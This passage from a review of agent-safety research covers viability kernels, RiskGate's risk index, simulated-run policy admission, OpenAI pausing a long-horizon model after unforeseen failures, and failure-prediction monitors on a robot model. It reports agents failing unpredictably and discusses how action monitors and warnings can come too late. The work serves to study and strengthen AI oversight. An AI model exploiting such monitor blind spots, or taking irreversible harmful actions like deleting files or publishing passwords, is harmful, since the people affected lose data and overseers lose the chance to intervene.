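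The quantities in the kernel also describe the agent's behaviour and the controls on it, rather than the world, so an agent could stay within every limit and still delete the wrong file. The researchers have written the software and worked through two attacks on paper, but leave measuring its performance to later work.

RiskGate also combines the distances to the three limits into one index, a weighted sum with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and fits a straight line to its last 50 values to predict when it will reach zero. If the distances are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.8, the index is 0.53, although the agent has already crossed the second limit. Because the index can reach zero after the first violation, the prediction can overestimate the time left, which is the unsafe direction for a warning. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless call the estimate conservative, and rely on a separate check of each limit to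 catch such cases.

### Judging a policy by many simulated runs

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating whole runs before allowing a policy to act. Its system, MAP-AI, estimates two risks for each policy: the probability that a run breaks a constraint, and the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. Among the policies below a limit on both risks, it chooses the one with the highest average reward. Because the test covers entire runs, it can detect an early action that causes harm much later.

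The only reported figures come from a small simulation without a language model. Each run has 20 steps, and at each step there is a 2 per cent chance that conditions turn bad for the rest of the run. A cautious policy earns 1 point per step in good conditions, and an aggressive one earns 1.2. Both lose 2 points per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when bad conditions begin. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

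The cautious policy breaks the constraint only if conditions turn bad at the first step, which has a probability of 2 per cent. The aggressive policy breaks it if they turn bad at any of the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent. Duffey's 200,000 simulated runs per policy gave the same percentages as these hand calculations. The average totals were almost equal, at 8.9 and 8.8 points, so comparing averages would not have shown the difference in risk.

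The simulation illustrates the definition but does not test it on an agent. Neither policy reacts to the change in conditions. Duffey describes further tests with human intervention and the threat of shutdown, but reports no numbers for them. He also acknowledges that every estimate depends on the scenarios chosen for the simulation.

The agent in Duffey's example can act, ask a person or abort. He assumes that asking and aborting remove the risk of catastrophe. RiskGate's theorem makes a similar assumption about stopping. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that has not yet sent a payment, but false for one that is steering a moving car or has left a website offline.

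### Monitoring action sequences at OpenAI

Developers have begun to monitor whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. It then built new tests from these failures, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole action sequences and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

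OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to intervene, pause or roll back. Monitoring a sequence of actions can reveal a pattern that no single action shows. But it does not guarantee viability, because the monitor may recognise a dangerous sequence only when it is too late to prevent the harm. A pause helps only if the agent's actions can wait, and a rollback helps only if their effects can be undone.

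### Measuring a point of no return

To find out whether warnings come early enough, researchers have to estimate when recovery becomes impossible. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, did this for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 500 times in a simulator on ten household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove. OpenVLA completed the task within the 520-step limit in 51.6 per cent of runs, and the rest counted as failures.

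For the failed runs in their test set, they restored saved simulator states and let the model continue four times from each. They made its choices partly random because otherwise it would have repeated the recorded failure. They estimated each state's recoverability as the share of continuations that succeeded. The point of no return is the earliest tested state at which this share is at or below 10 per cent and stays there from that point on, which with four continuations means that none succeeds.

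They also trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the model's internal activity. The table compares its alarms with the estimated point of no return at three thresholds.

| Predicted probability of failure that triggers an alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs with an alarm in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
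| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The lowest threshold gave useful warning of most failures but would have interrupted nearly two-thirds of the successful runs. At the highest threshold, false alarms were rare, but two-thirds of the failures had no alarm before the point of no return. Counting every alarm before the end of the run would have overstated how useful the warnings were, because some came when recovery was already unlikely.

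The estimates are rough. If one continuation in five would succeed from a state, all four attempts will still fail 41 per cent of the time. Requiring later states to fail as well reduces this error but does not remove it. Late in a run, continuations may also fail only because time runs out. With fewer than 100 steps left, 0.2 per cent succeeded, compared with about 20 per cent with 200 left. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 from their main accuracy comparison.

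The method also measures what this model can do, whereas the viability kernel depends on what any policy could do. In one run, the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and random movements sometimes freed it. But when it was carrying an object, the same randomness made it drop the object more often. One successful continuation shows that recovery is possible in the simulator, but recovery may still be possible even if four continuations fail.

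Researchers could apply the same procedure to a software agent by copying its virtual computer and running several continuations from the copy. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a language-model agent's partly completed run as recoverable if some continuation that follows the remaining plan still reaches the correct answer.

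They prove, under stated conditions, that guidance helps at a given point only if it favours recoverable continuations over the others. Suppose one continuation in ten is recoverable. Giving the recoverable ones nine times as much weight raises the chance of staying recoverable from 10 to 50 per cent, while giving the others nine times as much weight lowers it to about 1 per cent. Detailed instructions can therefore make an agent less reliable if they do not fit the situation. In both this definition and the robot experiment, however, recovery means completing the task. A run can complete the task and still do harm on the way, so a safety test would have to count the continuations that avoid harm.

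### What does not carry over from control

Control engineers usually agree on what the state of a system is. In the driving simulator, three numbers give the car's position and heading. For an agent that reads email and edits files, the relevant state may include every file, the permissions on each account and what other people intend to do. Pandya and colleagues use the language model's representation as the state, while Marín and Chaudhary use seven measurements of behaviour, together with thresholds. The same situation may look safe in one description and unsafe in the other, and either description may omit a fact that determines whether it is safe.

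An engineer can test a model of a car's motion by driving the car, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how a customer will answer a message or what an unfamiliar program will do. Pandya and colleagues list the method's need for a simulator with trustworthy outcomes as a limitation. The driving results illustrate the risk of training without one, since the trained model's failure rate rose from 16.2 to 55.6 per cent when a language-model judge replaced the correct steering choices as the source of reward.

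It is easy to define failure as a collision or a cart total above 50 dollars, but much harder to list every state in which an agent has misled a customer or exposed private information. Rules, people or other language models can help define such failures, but each may miss cases. The current guardrail also learns one fixed definition of failure, and Pandya and colleagues leave adapting it to different users' needs for future work.

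An agent that deletes the only copy of a file or publishes a password has failed as soon as it acts, and no later action can restore safety. A guardrail must therefore predict the result of such an act beforehand.

Developers can make some of these acts reversible by changing the system around the agent. A backup makes a deletion recoverable, and a ten-minute delay before sending an email gives a person or a monitor time to cancel it. These measures enlarge the viability kernel without changing the model. They also make it easier to sample continuations, because a researcher can restore a deleted file between attempts. Researchers cannot undo an email that someone has read, so they have to sample continuations in an isolated copy of the system, where they can only guess the recipient's reaction.
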